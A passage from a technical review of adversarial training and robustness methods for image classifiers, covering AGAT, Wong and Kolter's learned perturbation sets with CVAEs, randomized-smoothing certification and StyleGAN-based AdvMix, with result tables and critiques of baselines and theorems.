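x_s = a·x + b·y + c
y_s = d·x + e·y + f

Here, AGAT's attributes are the six coefficients of the 2 by 3 affine matrix. With a = e = 1 and the rest zero, the image stays unchanged. Changing c or f shifts it. Setting a = e = 0.5 doubles the size of the digit, because the new image then shows only the middle half of the old one in each direction. Setting a = e = cos φ, b = −sin φ and d = sin φ rotates the image by an angle φ.

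The reading point usually falls between pixels, so the sampler blends the nearest ones. Suppose c = 0.25 and the other coefficients leave the picture unchanged. The new pixel at (3, 5) reads from (3.25, 5), a quarter of the way from an old pixel of value 0.2 to its right-hand neighbour of value 0.8, so its value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If c rises by 0.1, this value rises to 0.41, so the derivative with respect to c is 0.6, the difference between the two old pixel values. The derivative with respect to a is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, because stretching moves pixels more the further they are from the centre. When the reading point also falls between two rows, the sampler blends four pixels in the same way. Copying the nearest pixel instead would make the value jump from 0.2 to 0.8, as with the hard-edged square.

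The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss for all six coefficients. This gradient is exact but very local, so a pixel that reads from black background has a derivative of zero even if the digit begins three columns away. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) criticises this sampler as unreliable for learning transformations. Engstrom and colleagues used the same component to attack an ordinary digit classifier. Their 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy to 79.84%, while the worst of ten random transformations reduced it to 73.32% and a full grid search reduced it to 26.02%. They attribute the gradient attack's weaker result to large flat regions in the loss.

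### Turned, shifted and resized digits

The digits come from MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel images. The test rotates them by up to 45 degrees, shifts them by up to 10 pixels in each direction and scales them by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, all at random. AGAT adds generated images equal to 30% of the training set. Besides GUD and M-ADA, the comparison includes the learned perturbation sets of Wong and Kolter, whose generator had already trained on pairs showing such transformations. The scores are percentages of digits correctly labelled:

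| Training method | Rotation | Shift | Scaling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.44 | 27.67 | 95.76 | 21.91 |
| GUD | 86.08 | 29.09 | 97.89 | 23.10 |
| M-ADA | 87.37 | 29.25 | 98.32 | 22.68 |
| Learned perturbation sets | 87.86 | 45.36 | 96.00 | 39.38 |
| AGAT with affine formula | 84.93 | 52.95 | 96.11 | 41.43 |

AGAT nearly doubles the accuracy of ordinary training when all three changes occur together, and most of this gain seems to come from shifts. On rotation alone, it gains half a point, less than any other method in the table, including the two that only change pixels.

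This is odd, because the formula can produce every test rotation. One likely reason is that the search varies the six coefficients independently. A shift needs a change in only one of them, but a rotation needs four to change together in the right proportions. Changing b alone, for example, skews the digit. Searching over an angle, two offsets and a scale factor would have removed this problem and matched the test more closely.

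Adding more generated images improves accuracy on shifts but not on rotations. When the added images amount to 70% of the training set and AGAT generates them every epoch, accuracy reaches 62.76% on shifts and 51.13% on the combination. Accuracy on rotations stays between 83.8% and 86.4% whatever the amount. The 51.13% can't be compared fairly with the 39.38% for learned perturbation sets, because those were limited to 30% added images.

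The role of the search is unclear here as well. With the weights used for digits, the reward for attribute distance multiplies the gap between α′ and α by 1 + 10μ at each step, where μ is the step size. The preprint's step size of 0.0001 would widen the gap by about 1% over ten steps. The published version's 0.1 would double the gap at each step, multiplying it by 1,024 over ten steps, and most digits would leave the frame unless the classification term prevented it.

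An ablation suggests that the search did move. Removing the consistency term lowered accuracy on the combination by 3.6 to 13.3 points, depending on how many images were added. If the term affects only the search, and the search had hardly moved, removing the term should have made little difference. The term may help simply because it roughly doubles the pull towards digits that the classifier still recognises.

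### The missing baseline of random transformations

The obvious alternative is to train on images rotated, shifted and scaled by random amounts. This uses the same formula but requires no search. Gokhale and colleagues didn't include it among their baselines.

Other experiments suggest that it would have been hard to beat. Jaderberg and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network directly on randomly rotated, scaled and shifted digits, and its error was 0.8%. The comparison is inexact because their digits sat in a larger, 42 by 42 pixel frame, the largest scale factor was 1.2, and training ran for 150,000 batches instead of 12 epochs. If the AGAT test kept the original frame, a shift of 10 pixels would also have cut off part of many digits and made some unreadable. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain most of the gap between 99% and 41%.

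Engstrom and colleagues most cleanly separate the effect of training on varied transformations from the effect of searching for the worst ones. They trained one set of classifiers on random rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image size, and another set on the worst of ten such transformations for each image. They tested both sets on random transformations and on the worst one in a grid. ImageNet, the third dataset here, consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

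| Training | MNIST, random | MNIST, worst | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, worst | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.23 | 26.02 | 60.93 | 2.80 | 63.39 | 31.42 |
| Random transformations | 99.35 | 95.79 | 90.92 | 58.90 | 68.60 | 32.90 |
| Worst of ten | 99.37 | 97.32 | 92.35 | 69.17 | 73.19 | 52.76 |

On digits, random variety in training accounts for almost all of the improvement, and the search adds 0.02 points on random tests. On ImageNet's worst cases, the search adds nearly 20 points, while random variety alone adds less than two. A search can therefore be well worth the extra computation, but one would expect it to matter least in AGAT's digit experiment, which uses an easy dataset and random test transformations.

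The user also doesn't need to know the exact range in advance. Digit classifiers trained on random transformations from a wider range than the test range, up to 40 degrees and 4 pixels, did slightly better on the worst cases (96.95%) than classifiers trained on the test range itself.

### Blur and noise as a stand-in for fifteen corruptions

The photograph experiment uses a deliberately crude surrogate. The test set is CIFAR-10-C, which contains artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images in the style of ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness*. It has 15 corruptions, including fog, snow, several blurs, three kinds of noise and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Gokhale and colleagues used only the most severe level.

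Their surrogate has two attributes. The first, α₁, sets the width of a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The second sets the strength of the random noise added afterwards. If the program draws one standard random number r per pixel and adds α₂·r, the derivative of that pixel with respect to α₂ is just r. (The printed formula applies a Gaussian curve to the pixel values themselves, but the text makes clear that they mean a blur filter.)

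The two strongest competitors are test-time training and adversarial logit pairing. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) updates the classifier on each test image before classifying it. The program rotates the image by some number of quarter turns and the network predicts that number, so the update needs no label. Adversarial logit pairing trains on PGD attacks in pixel space and pushes the classifier to give similar outputs for the original and attacked images.

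| Method | Unaltered | Weather | Blur | Noise | Digital | Reported average | Mean of the 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.6 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 71.6 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| Test-time training | 92.1 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 54.2 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 83.5 | 60.9 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| AGAT, blur only | 91.3 | 78.4 | 75.1 | 49.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 69.1 |
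| AGAT, noise only | 90.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 62.4 | 73.1 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| AGAT, both | 89.3 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 65.8 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 |

The last column gives averages recalculated from the individual corruption scores, because the reported averages were not all calculated the same way. The 70.5 reported for test-time training includes accuracy on unaltered images as a sixteenth score, but the 72.3 for AGAT does not. In the recalculated averages, AGAT leads the best competitor, adversarial logit pairing, by about 2.4 points.

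Logit pairing is clearly the best method on noise but scores only 35.2% on fog and 26.4% on low contrast. Testing only at the highest severity also makes it look better than it would across all levels. At the mildest level, the scores of Sun and colleagues average 82.1% for logit pairing and 84.5% for a plain classifier. AGAT may have a similar weakness, since it loses a little accuracy on unaltered images, but there are no results at milder levels to check.

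Gokhale and colleagues report that AGAT is best on weather, blur and digital corruptions. This is true of the blur-only version, which is weak on noise (49.3%). The combined version has the best average, but it beats the competitors only on weather. It equals ordinary training on digital corruptions and is worse than ordinary training on four of the fifteen corruptions (JPEG compression, pixelation, elastic distortion and brightness).

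The surrogate also overlaps with the test, since Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen corruptions. Without the three noise types, AGAT averages 74.0% and ordinary training 70.4%, which cuts the gain from 7.0 points to 3.6. Still, a surrogate evidently doesn't have to reproduce a corruption to help with it. Blur doesn't look like fog, yet blur alone raises the weather score by nearly 8 points, perhaps because fog also weakens fine detail.

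The noise-only version is the hardest to reconcile with the argument for changing attributes rather than pixels. Adding noise changes pixels directly, and the search adjusts only one number, yet this version comes within a point of the full method. It might do little more than train with noise of a sensible strength. The experiment has no control with random strengths to rule this out, and its search uses the same tiny step size as the colour experiments.

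Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, compared two classifiers on ImageNet-C. One was trained on Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength, and the other against a small network that learned to produce the most damaging noise of a fixed L2 size. The learned noise fooled an ordinary classifier at a median L2 size of 16.2, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise, but it was only slightly better as training data. Accuracy rose from 39.2% with ordinary training to 49.4% with Gaussian noise and 51.1% with learned noise. With the noise corruptions left out of the test, the figures were 42.3%, 47.1% and 47.7%, so tuned Gaussian noise gave about nine-tenths of the gain from learned noise on the other corruptions.

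### Where CIFAR-10-C stands now

AGAT's 72.3% dates from 2020 and is no longer competitive. Even then, the online version of test-time training averaged 79.6% at the same severity. Unlike AGAT, it learns from a stream of unlabelled test images, keeping its updates from one image to the next.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three newer methods that adapt to batches of unlabelled test images. At the highest severity, the methods averaged between 79.56% and 81.42%, compared with 56.49% for the same network without adaptation.

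Among classifiers that stay fixed during testing, the top score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C leaderboard was 92.78% in August 2025. That score is an average over all five severities, so it isn't directly comparable to 72.3%. But the top entry scores 96.56% on unaltered images, and if it does no better than that on the four milder levels, it must average at least 77.7% on the most severe one.

The two entries tied at 92.78% are an ensemble of pruned networks and a method that mixes random augmentations with noise. Neither needs an adversarial search. The third-place entry, at 92.17%, uses super-resolution and autoencoder networks to make adversarial augmentations, and is the most similar to AGAT of the entries near the top. A much simpler entry, which adds Gaussian noise to half of each training batch, scores 85.04%, compared with 73.46% for ordinary training of a larger network.

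## Learning the perturbations from pairs of images

Gokhale and colleagues had to guess that blur and noise would approximate snow and fog. Wong and Kolter instead learn the surrogate from pairs of an image x and its changed version x̃, such as a frog with and without fog or a dining room under different lamps, so nobody has to list attributes or write a formula.

### From pairs to a ball of codes

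The surrogate is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which consists of three networks trained together:

- The encoder receives both x and x̃ and summarises the change as a latent code z, about 500 numbers long in the main experiment. It returns a mean and a standard deviation for each number.
- The decoder g receives x and z and tries to reproduce x̃.
- The prior network receives only x. It returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each number, which describe the codes to expect for this image before anyone knows the change.

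The surrogate needs the prior because the encoder requires x̃, and it is meant to produce changed images that nobody has recorded.

Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of x̃ given x:

log p(x̃ | x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] − KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the encoder's distribution over codes, p is the prior's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. The decoder's output has a normal distribution with variance 1 around g(x, z), so the first term is minus half the squared error, plus a constant. The second term penalises codes that the prior did not expect. Suppose the prior gives one number of the code a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the encoder gives it 3 and 0.5 for a foggy picture. The KL for that number is ½(0.25 + 9 − 1 − log 0.25), or about 4.8, so the unusual code is worthwhile only if it lowers the squared error by more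 than about 9.6. (For the image corruptions, Wong and Kolter multiply the KL by 0.01, which makes informative codes much cheaper.)

After training, they discard the encoder and keep the other two networks. The perturbation set is

S(x) = { g(x, μ(x) + σ(x)·u) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε }

The attack is again limited to a norm ball, but the ball now contains codes instead of pixel changes. The decoder turns each code u in the ball into an image, and a small change in u can turn a sharp picture into a foggy one. PGD works as before, except that it searches over u, and the projection shrinks u to length ε whenever u is longer than that.

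To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode held-out pairs, measure how far each code lies from the prior's mean in units of σ(x), and take the largest distance. A large radius covers more of the real changes but also includes more images that never occur, and they prefer to err on the large side. But the largest distance depends entirely on the most extreme pair. *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2024) uses the same construction outside vision, for planning under uncertainty. It uses calibration data to choose a radius so that the set contains a stated share of real cases with a stated confidence. This seems a better rule for images too.

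### Two tests for a learned set

Wong and Kolter's coverage and likelihood tests correspond to two formal properties. The necessary subset property holds at error δ if S(x) contains an image within distance δ of the real x̃. The sufficient likelihood property holds at level δ if the surrogate's probability density at x̃, averaged over random codes in the ball, is at least δ. Both can be measured on test images held out from the CVAE's training.

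They say that a pixel norm ball passes the first test with zero error. This is true only for changes that come from the ball itself. If x̃ is x plus noise of at most 8/255, it lies in the 8/255 ball by definition, but an image in which a square has grown by four pixels does not. The set of all possible images also passes the first test, and a blog post on the method by Locus Lab (2020), Kolter's research group, presents the second test as the remedy for this.

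The second test does penalise sets that are mostly junk, but it is an average, so it can't exclude rare bad members. Wong and Kolter acknowledge this in an appendix, with the example of a function that has a spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the function's average goes to zero while its maximum goes to infinity, and an inner search looks for exactly this kind of spike.

They also report the largest distance from x̃ that a search can find within the set. It is 0.17 for the image corruptions, compared with 0.029 for random codes and about 0.005 for the best code (all mean squared errors). But a large distance doesn't show that an image is unreal. A digit turned 45 degrees to the left is far from the same digit turned to the right, and both are legitimate. Detecting unreal images would require comparing each member of the set with all real changes, and the data contain only a few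 of those changes.

Another weakness is that they measure the second property by the average squared error of random draws instead of the likelihood in the definition. Suppose the only real changes to a picture are a version 0.1 brighter and a version 0.1 darker, equally common. A perfect surrogate draws each half the time, so its squared error per pixel against the brighter version is 0 or 0.04, and 0.02 on average. A useless surrogate that always returns the original picture scores better, at 0.01. The likelihood ranks them correctly. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the perfect surrogate reaches half the maximum possible density and the useless one about two ten-millionths of it. Wong and Kolter are right that a low average error guarantees a high likelihood, but a high error may only mean that the real changes are varied.

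The method can be checked on digits, where the changes are known. For random rotation, scaling and placement, the best code had an error of 0.11, while random codes averaged 0.54, so the code carries information about the change. One changed version per digit was enough to learn this. However, the decoder contained five spatial transformers, which built in much of the formula for these changes. For random pixel noise of up to 0.3, the best code reduced the error only from 0.32 to about 0.25, as expected, since noise has no pattern to compress. This suggests that the method suits changes that a modest number of factors can describe.

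### What the theorems guarantee

Wong and Kolter prove that good training leads to both properties. They assume that all the distributions are normal with independent entries, that the average log-likelihood in the training bound has reached R, and that the KL divergence of the i-th number in the code is at most K_i/2. Then E = −2R − m log 2π, where m is the number of pixel values, is an upper limit on the average squared error when the decoder uses the encoder's codes. Let r be the radius that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution.

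Theorem 1 states that some code u satisfies both

‖u‖ ≤ B·r + √(ΣK_i)  and  ‖g(x, μ(x) + σ(x)·u) − x̃‖² ≤ E/(1 − α)

where B is at least 1 and depends on the K_i. The proof begins with the codes within r of the encoder's mean, measured in the encoder's standard deviations. If all of them had an error above E/(1 − α), they alone would push the average above E, because they hold a share 1 − α of the probability. So at least one has a low error. Its distance from the prior's mean is at most its distance from the encoder's mean plus the gap between the two means, and the KL limits both the gap and the difference in scale.

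By Theorem 2, the average squared error of random codes within radius r is at most H·E/(1 − α), where H grows exponentially with r and the K_i.

These bounds are too loose to be very informative about the experiments. For the image corruptions, the average KL is 69.3, so √(ΣK_i) is about 11.8. With about 500 numbers in the code, r has to be about 22 to contain half of the probability. Theorem 1 then guarantees a good code within a radius of at least 34, but Wong and Kolter use a set of radius 28. At radius 28, H is more than e⁴⁰⁰, which makes Theorem 2 vacuous.

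They also note that the guarantees become exact as E and the K_i go to zero, though practical networks may not reach that limit. In fact, E and the K_i can't all go to zero if an image has several changed versions, because with zero KL the code carries no information about which version to produce. Telling apart 12 equally common corruptions takes an average KL of at least log 12, or about 2.5. The theorems explain why minimizing the training objective should improve the learned set, but the evidence that the set is accurate comes from the measured errors.

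### Twelve corruptions in one model

The main experiment uses 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. Wong and Kolter leave out the three noise types because they resemble pixel attacks. The 12 corruptions give 600,000 training pairs, and a single CVAE learns them all. The unseen corruptions are Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Training the CVAE took 22 hours on one graphics card, and adversarial training took another 28.

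The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three columns show accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack on the code, at three radii.

| Training | Unaltered | 12 corruptions | 3 unseen | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Original corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the CVAE | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
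| Adversarial search in the CVAE | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| L∞ pixel attacks | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

(The running text of the paper gives 17.8% at radius 3.9 for training on the original corrupted images. The paper's own table has 37.2% there, as does the blog post.)

Without an attack, adversarial training and training on random samples score within 0.3 points of each other on unaltered, corrupted and unseen images. The search helps only under attack, by 12.2 points at radius 10.2.

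The CVAE's random samples are better training data than the corrupted images it learned from, by 2.8 points on the 12 corruptions and 4.6 on the unseen ones. Wong and Kolter tuned the learning rate for the corrupted-image baseline, so a poorly chosen rate doesn't explain the difference. The corrupted images show each corruption only at full strength, whereas the decoder also produces mixtures and intermediate cases, such as one between fog and blur. This variety probably explains some of the gain, including the 3.9 points on unaltered images.

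The three radii are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths of real codes. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, frost, fog, elastic distortion and glass blur, so the results at radii 2.7 and 3.9 provide little evidence about weather corruptions.

Wong and Kolter also certify some predictions with randomized smoothing. The classifier labels many versions of an image, made from codes with added Gaussian noise, and the majority label is the prediction. If that label's share is at least p with high confidence, the prediction stays the same for any code within σΦ⁻¹(p) of the centre, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function. With σ = 3.19, they certify 86.7% of images at radius 2.7, 39.4% at 3.9 and none at 10.2. Reducing σ to 0.84 gives 92.5% accuracy on the 12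 corruptions, which is near-identical to the result at σ = 1.22 and better than all others in these comparisons, but certifies only 34.7% of images at radius 2.7.

They chose σ so that 10.2 is the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify, and then only if every vote agrees, so certifying none at that radius is less damning than it sounds. They also suspect that the noise reaches too far out, and put its typical length at about 23, which appears to be the length for σ = 1. For a vector of about 500 numbers and σ = 3.19, the length should be about 71, far outside the perturbation set's radius of 28. The certificate remains valid, but it depends on votes over images that the set was meant to exclude.

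### Real rooms under 25 lights

The CIFAR-10 corruptions were generated by software, so the lighting experiment is a better test of learning perturbations from the real world. The Multi-Illumination dataset contains about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. None of the 25 is treated as the original, so the CVAE trains on random pairs from the same scene. The classifier has to label the material of every pixel, such as wood, fabric or ceramic, in 30 held-out scenes. The radii 7.35, 8.81 and 17 are the 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the code lengths.

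| Training | Real test photographs | Radius 7.35 | Radius 8.81 | Radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| Real relit photographs | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Random samples from the CVAE | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Adversarial search in the CVAE | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

Here, training on the real photographs gives the best results on real test photographs, 3.5 points above adversarial training. It also beats training on random CVAE samples in every column, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. With 25 real lights per scene, the training data are already varied, and the CVAE's small errors may hurt more than its extra variety helps.

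Adversarial training does better under attack, but by only 1.4 points at the median radius, compared with 8.3 points at radius 17. Wong and Kolter note that attacks at radius 17 begin to cast dark shadows that obscure objects. A real lamp can do this too, but it is hard to tell whether the room could produce these particular shadows. If a shadow hides a surface entirely, no classifier can identify its material.

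The certified model correctly labels 30.7% of the pixels in relit photographs, fewer than a model trained under one fixed light. It certifies 12.4% of pixels at radius 7.35. Locus Lab describes this as robustness to 50% of the lighting variations, which fairly describes the code lengths. But a user would probably choose the model that labels 45.2% of pixels correctly without a certificate.

### Measuring robustness inside the learned set

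The attack columns in both tables have a circularity problem, because the decoder that produces the attacks also produced the training images for two of the methods. Only the classifiers from those two methods were trained on images with whatever traces the decoder leaves.

Adversarial training leads training on the original corrupted images by 37.8 points at radius 10.2, but by only 2.6 on the real corruptions. Part of the difference is legitimate, since an average over real corruptions can hide a few severe failures that a worst-case search would find. But the attack may also be exploiting images that only this decoder makes, and the published results can't separate the two effects. Wong and Kolter acknowledge part of the problem, warning that training against a given set of changes should be expected to do best on that set, and that the pixel-based methods had no access to corrupted images.

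Simple tests could have avoided the circularity. Every CIFAR-10 test image has 12 real corrupted versions, so one could count the images that a classifier labels correctly in all 12, and likewise the pixels it labels correctly under all 25 lights. Both counts measure the worst case over real images and need no decoder. Attacking through a second, separately trained CVAE with a different architecture would also show how much of the robustness depends on quirks specific to the first. The paper includes none of these tests, so the case for using the search instead of random samples rests on attacks through the same CVAE.

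Locus Lab argues that the worst loss inside the set is an upper bound on the worst loss over the observed changes. The bound holds only if the classifier treats a real image and its nearest copy in the set alike.

### Later work on learned sets

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) replace the random votes with a proof. They train CVAEs as Wong and Kolter do, then join the decoder and classifier into one network that takes the code as input. A verifier checks that every code within a given radius leads to the right label. The decoder ends in sigmoid functions, whose curves are hard to reason about exactly, so the verifier encloses each curve between straight lines. If these lines produce a false alarm, the verifier tightens them around that case and tries again.

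The proofs cover only small networks and small radii. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier under fog, the verifier certified 84 of 100 images at radius 0.1, 64 at 0.2 and 11 at 0.5. For sheared digits, it certified 76, 4 and 0 at the same radii. Training on images from a learned model of the shear raised the share of images certified at radius 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%.

Two other training methods that did not use the shear model had nearly the same accuracy on generated sheared digits (78.7% and 79.5%), but their certified shares were 37.0% and 73.8%, so accuracy on random samples evidently does not reliably predict worst-case performance.

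Wong and Kolter's theorems concern the existence of one good code and the average over random codes, and they don't constrain the worst images. Wu and colleagues overstate them by saying that they guarantee realistic images in the learned set, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which presents the same verification method, repeats the claim. Wu and colleagues do say that the theorems' assumptions may fail in practice, and they recommend inspecting the counterexamples to see whether the classifier or the decoder is at fault. This is probably the most practical check on unrealistic images so far.

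In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) address the exclusion of unsafe changes, which Wong and Kolter's tests don't check. They treat the direction from an image towards a training image of another class as unsafe. For each unsafe direction, they divide the distance a change moves the image in that direction by the distance at which the label would change. The largest ratio is the change's threat. Noise, motion blur and extra saturation can each alter a pixel by 240/255 and still have a low threat, while a change of the same size towards another class has a high one. The method doesn't generate realistic changes, but it could filter a decoder's output during the inner search.

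Niazi and colleagues shape noise by the differences among an image's nearest neighbours, which requires neither pairs nor a decoder. In a smile-detection test on 100 faces, they certified 92% at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The comparison favours their method, because its σ multiplies the spread among the neighbours, so the same σ should mean much less noise per pixel. The neighbours of a smiling face can also include serious ones, in which case the certified region may stretch towards a different label.

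In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learn a distribution of perturbations by making it as harmful as possible to the classifier within a pixel limit. This gives a cautious estimate of how often random disturbances cause errors when their distribution is unknown. Because the perturbations aren't learned from observed changes, they can't show what fog or lamplight does to a picture.

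Collecting pairs is the main burden for any method that learns from observed changes. Wu and colleagues give the example of photographing the same street at different times of day, and suggest that the effort may be justified where safety is critical. For many other changes, such as a different breed of dog in the same pose, there is no pair to photograph.

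## Searching the latent space of an image generator

An image generator learns from ordinary photographs, so it doesn't need paired images, and its latent codes can be searched like those of Wong and Kolter's model. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female in CelebA, a large public collection of celebrity photographs. They ran a gradient search over the attribute inputs of two kinds of face editor, AttGAN and the earlier Fader Networks.

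The classifier labels 99.7% of unaltered test faces correctly. On 500 of these faces, gradient search cut accuracy to 35% with a Fader Network that could change only age, and to 1% with one that could change age, chubbiness and paleness. The worst of ten random settings left accuracy at 96% and 81%, respectively. With AttGAN and five attributes, however, gradient search was less effective than random settings, leaving accuracy at 70.4% compared with 32.8%. It is also unclear how many of the successes are real mistakes, because some edits may have changed the sex that people see. One of AttGAN's five attributes was a moustache, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate.

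*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) used the same idea for training. Its method, AdvMix, searches the internal codes of the StyleGAN generator without using named attributes.

### Coarse and fine codes in StyleGAN

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, designed StyleGAN so that the code acts on the image separately at every scale. A mapping network turns 512 random numbers into a latent code of the same length. The main network starts from a fixed 4 by 4 grid and doubles the resolution until it reaches 1024 by 1024 pixels, with two layers at each of the nine resolutions. After every layer, the code resets the strength of each feature map h, a grid that records where the layer detects some pattern:

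h ← s · (h − mean(h)) / sd(h) + b

The network computes the scale s and the offset b from the code. The formula first removes the map's old mean and spread, so each pair of s and b affects only one convolution before a new pair replaces it. During training, Karras and colleagues also generate many of the images from two codes, switching from one to the other at a random layer. This trains the layers to work with codes that don't match.

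A user can therefore take the codes for some layers from one face and the rest from another. Codes for layers with resolutions of 4 and 8 pixels control pose, general hairstyle, face shape and eyeglasses. Those for layers at 16 and 32 pixels control smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open. Those for layers at 64 pixels and above mainly control the colour scheme and finest surface detail.

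AdvMix keeps a photograph's coarse codes and replaces the fine ones. In the face experiments, the fine codes are those for layers at 128 pixels and above, which are eight of the 18 layers. The published code starts one step lower, at 64. The classifier then receives the image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which should remove most of the fine texture and leave mainly changes in colour and lighting. AdvMix as tested makes little use of StyleGAN's ability to turn a head or widen a jaw.

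### The label-independence assumption

Let z∥ stand for the coarse codes and z⊥ for the fine ones. AdvMix assumes that

P(y | z∥, z⊥) = P(y | z∥)

Given the coarse codes z∥, the fine codes add no information about the label. The inner search can therefore keep the label y and maximise L(f(dec(z∥, z̃⊥); θ), y) over all allowed fine codes z̃⊥, where dec is the generator.

The assumption allows the fine codes to be correlated with the label. Gowal and colleagues noticed that bright skin and rosy cheeks make an ordinary smile detector more likely to predict "smiling". They suspect flash photography is the cause, since people often smile for a flash. The assumption still holds as long as the shape of the mouth is enough to determine the label.

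AdvMix fails when colour or texture determines the label. If the task is to classify hair colour, for example, AdvMix could give a photograph labelled "blond" the fine codes of a dark-haired person and train the classifier to call the result blond. The inner search maximises loss, so it would favour these mislabelled images.

Which codes can be exchanged without changing the label also depends on the generator. *On Leveraging Pretrained GANs for Generation with Limited Data* (2020) describes a similar exchange in another CelebA generator, where the codes that controlled colour also controlled sex and expression. The same exchange would make some of a smile detector's training labels wrong. Readers can check whether the label is preserved for only one of the four CelebA tasks that Gowal and colleagues report, because they withhold the names of the other three attributes as sensitive.

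### Encoding a photograph and searching its fine codes

To alter a real photograph, AdvMix first finds codes that reproduce it. It starts from the average code and uses gradient descent to adjust a separate copy for each of the generator's 18 layers, or 9,216 numbers in all. Over 2,000 steps, this reduces the difference between the generated image and the photograph, both in the pixels and in the features of a pretrained image classifier.

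Many codes reproduce a photograph about equally well, but some produce poor images when mixed with another face's codes. Gowal and colleagues therefore add another term to the loss. At each step they replace the fine codes with random ones and penalise the mixed image, at a fifth of the weight, if its features differ from the photograph's. This favours coarse codes that preserve the face by themselves.

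The inner search then works as follows:

1. Draw a random code, pass it through the mapping network, and combine its fine part with the photograph's coarse codes.
2. Move every number in the fine part by 0.005 in the direction that raises the loss, and keep it within 0.03 of its starting value. Do this seven times.
3. Repeat from five random starts and keep the image with the highest loss.

The limit of 0.03 applies around the random start, not around the photograph's own fine codes, so the colours can still change a lot.

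Gowal and colleagues compare AdvMix with random mixing, which draws one set of fine codes and uses it unchanged. AdvMix has two advantages over random mixing, the gradient steps and the choice among five starts, but it needs up to about 40 passes through the generator per training image instead of one. They didn't test the worst of five random draws without gradient steps, which would have separated the effects of the two advantages.

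### Three colours and a skewed generator

A controlled experiment with coloured MNIST digits shows when the search is worth its cost. Every digit is red, green or blue, and the classifier is linear. Gowal and colleagues trained StyleGAN on differently skewed sets of digits and used each version to train classifiers. The scores are percentages of test digits correctly labelled:

| Training method | Unbiased generator | 99% red | 99.9% red |
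|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | 88.55 | 83.18 | 53.56 |
| AdvMix | 85.07 | 85.02 | 85.00 |

Random mixing minimises the average loss over the colours, weighted by how often the generator produces each one. Suppose 99.9% of the digits are red, and the loss is 0.1 on red digits and 3 on green and blue ones. The average loss is then about 0.103, and reducing the loss on green and blue digits to 0.1 would lower the average by only 0.003. The worst-case loss stays at 3 until the classifier improves on green and blue. A directed search gives rare variations as much weight as common ones, as long as it can find them.

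The linear classifier makes the effect especially strong because it has separate weights for the red, green and blue values of every pixel. A pure red digit on a black background has zeros in the green and blue channels, so it contributes nothing to the gradient for those weights. If random mixing labelled 88.55% of red test digits correctly at the strongest skew, and the three colours were equally common in the test, it must have scored about 36% on the other two. In a related experiment with a convolutional network and mixed colours, random mixing scored 97.63% and AdvMix 98.79% at the strongest skew. Gowal and colleagues attribute the small gap to the colours, which all contain some red, green and blue.

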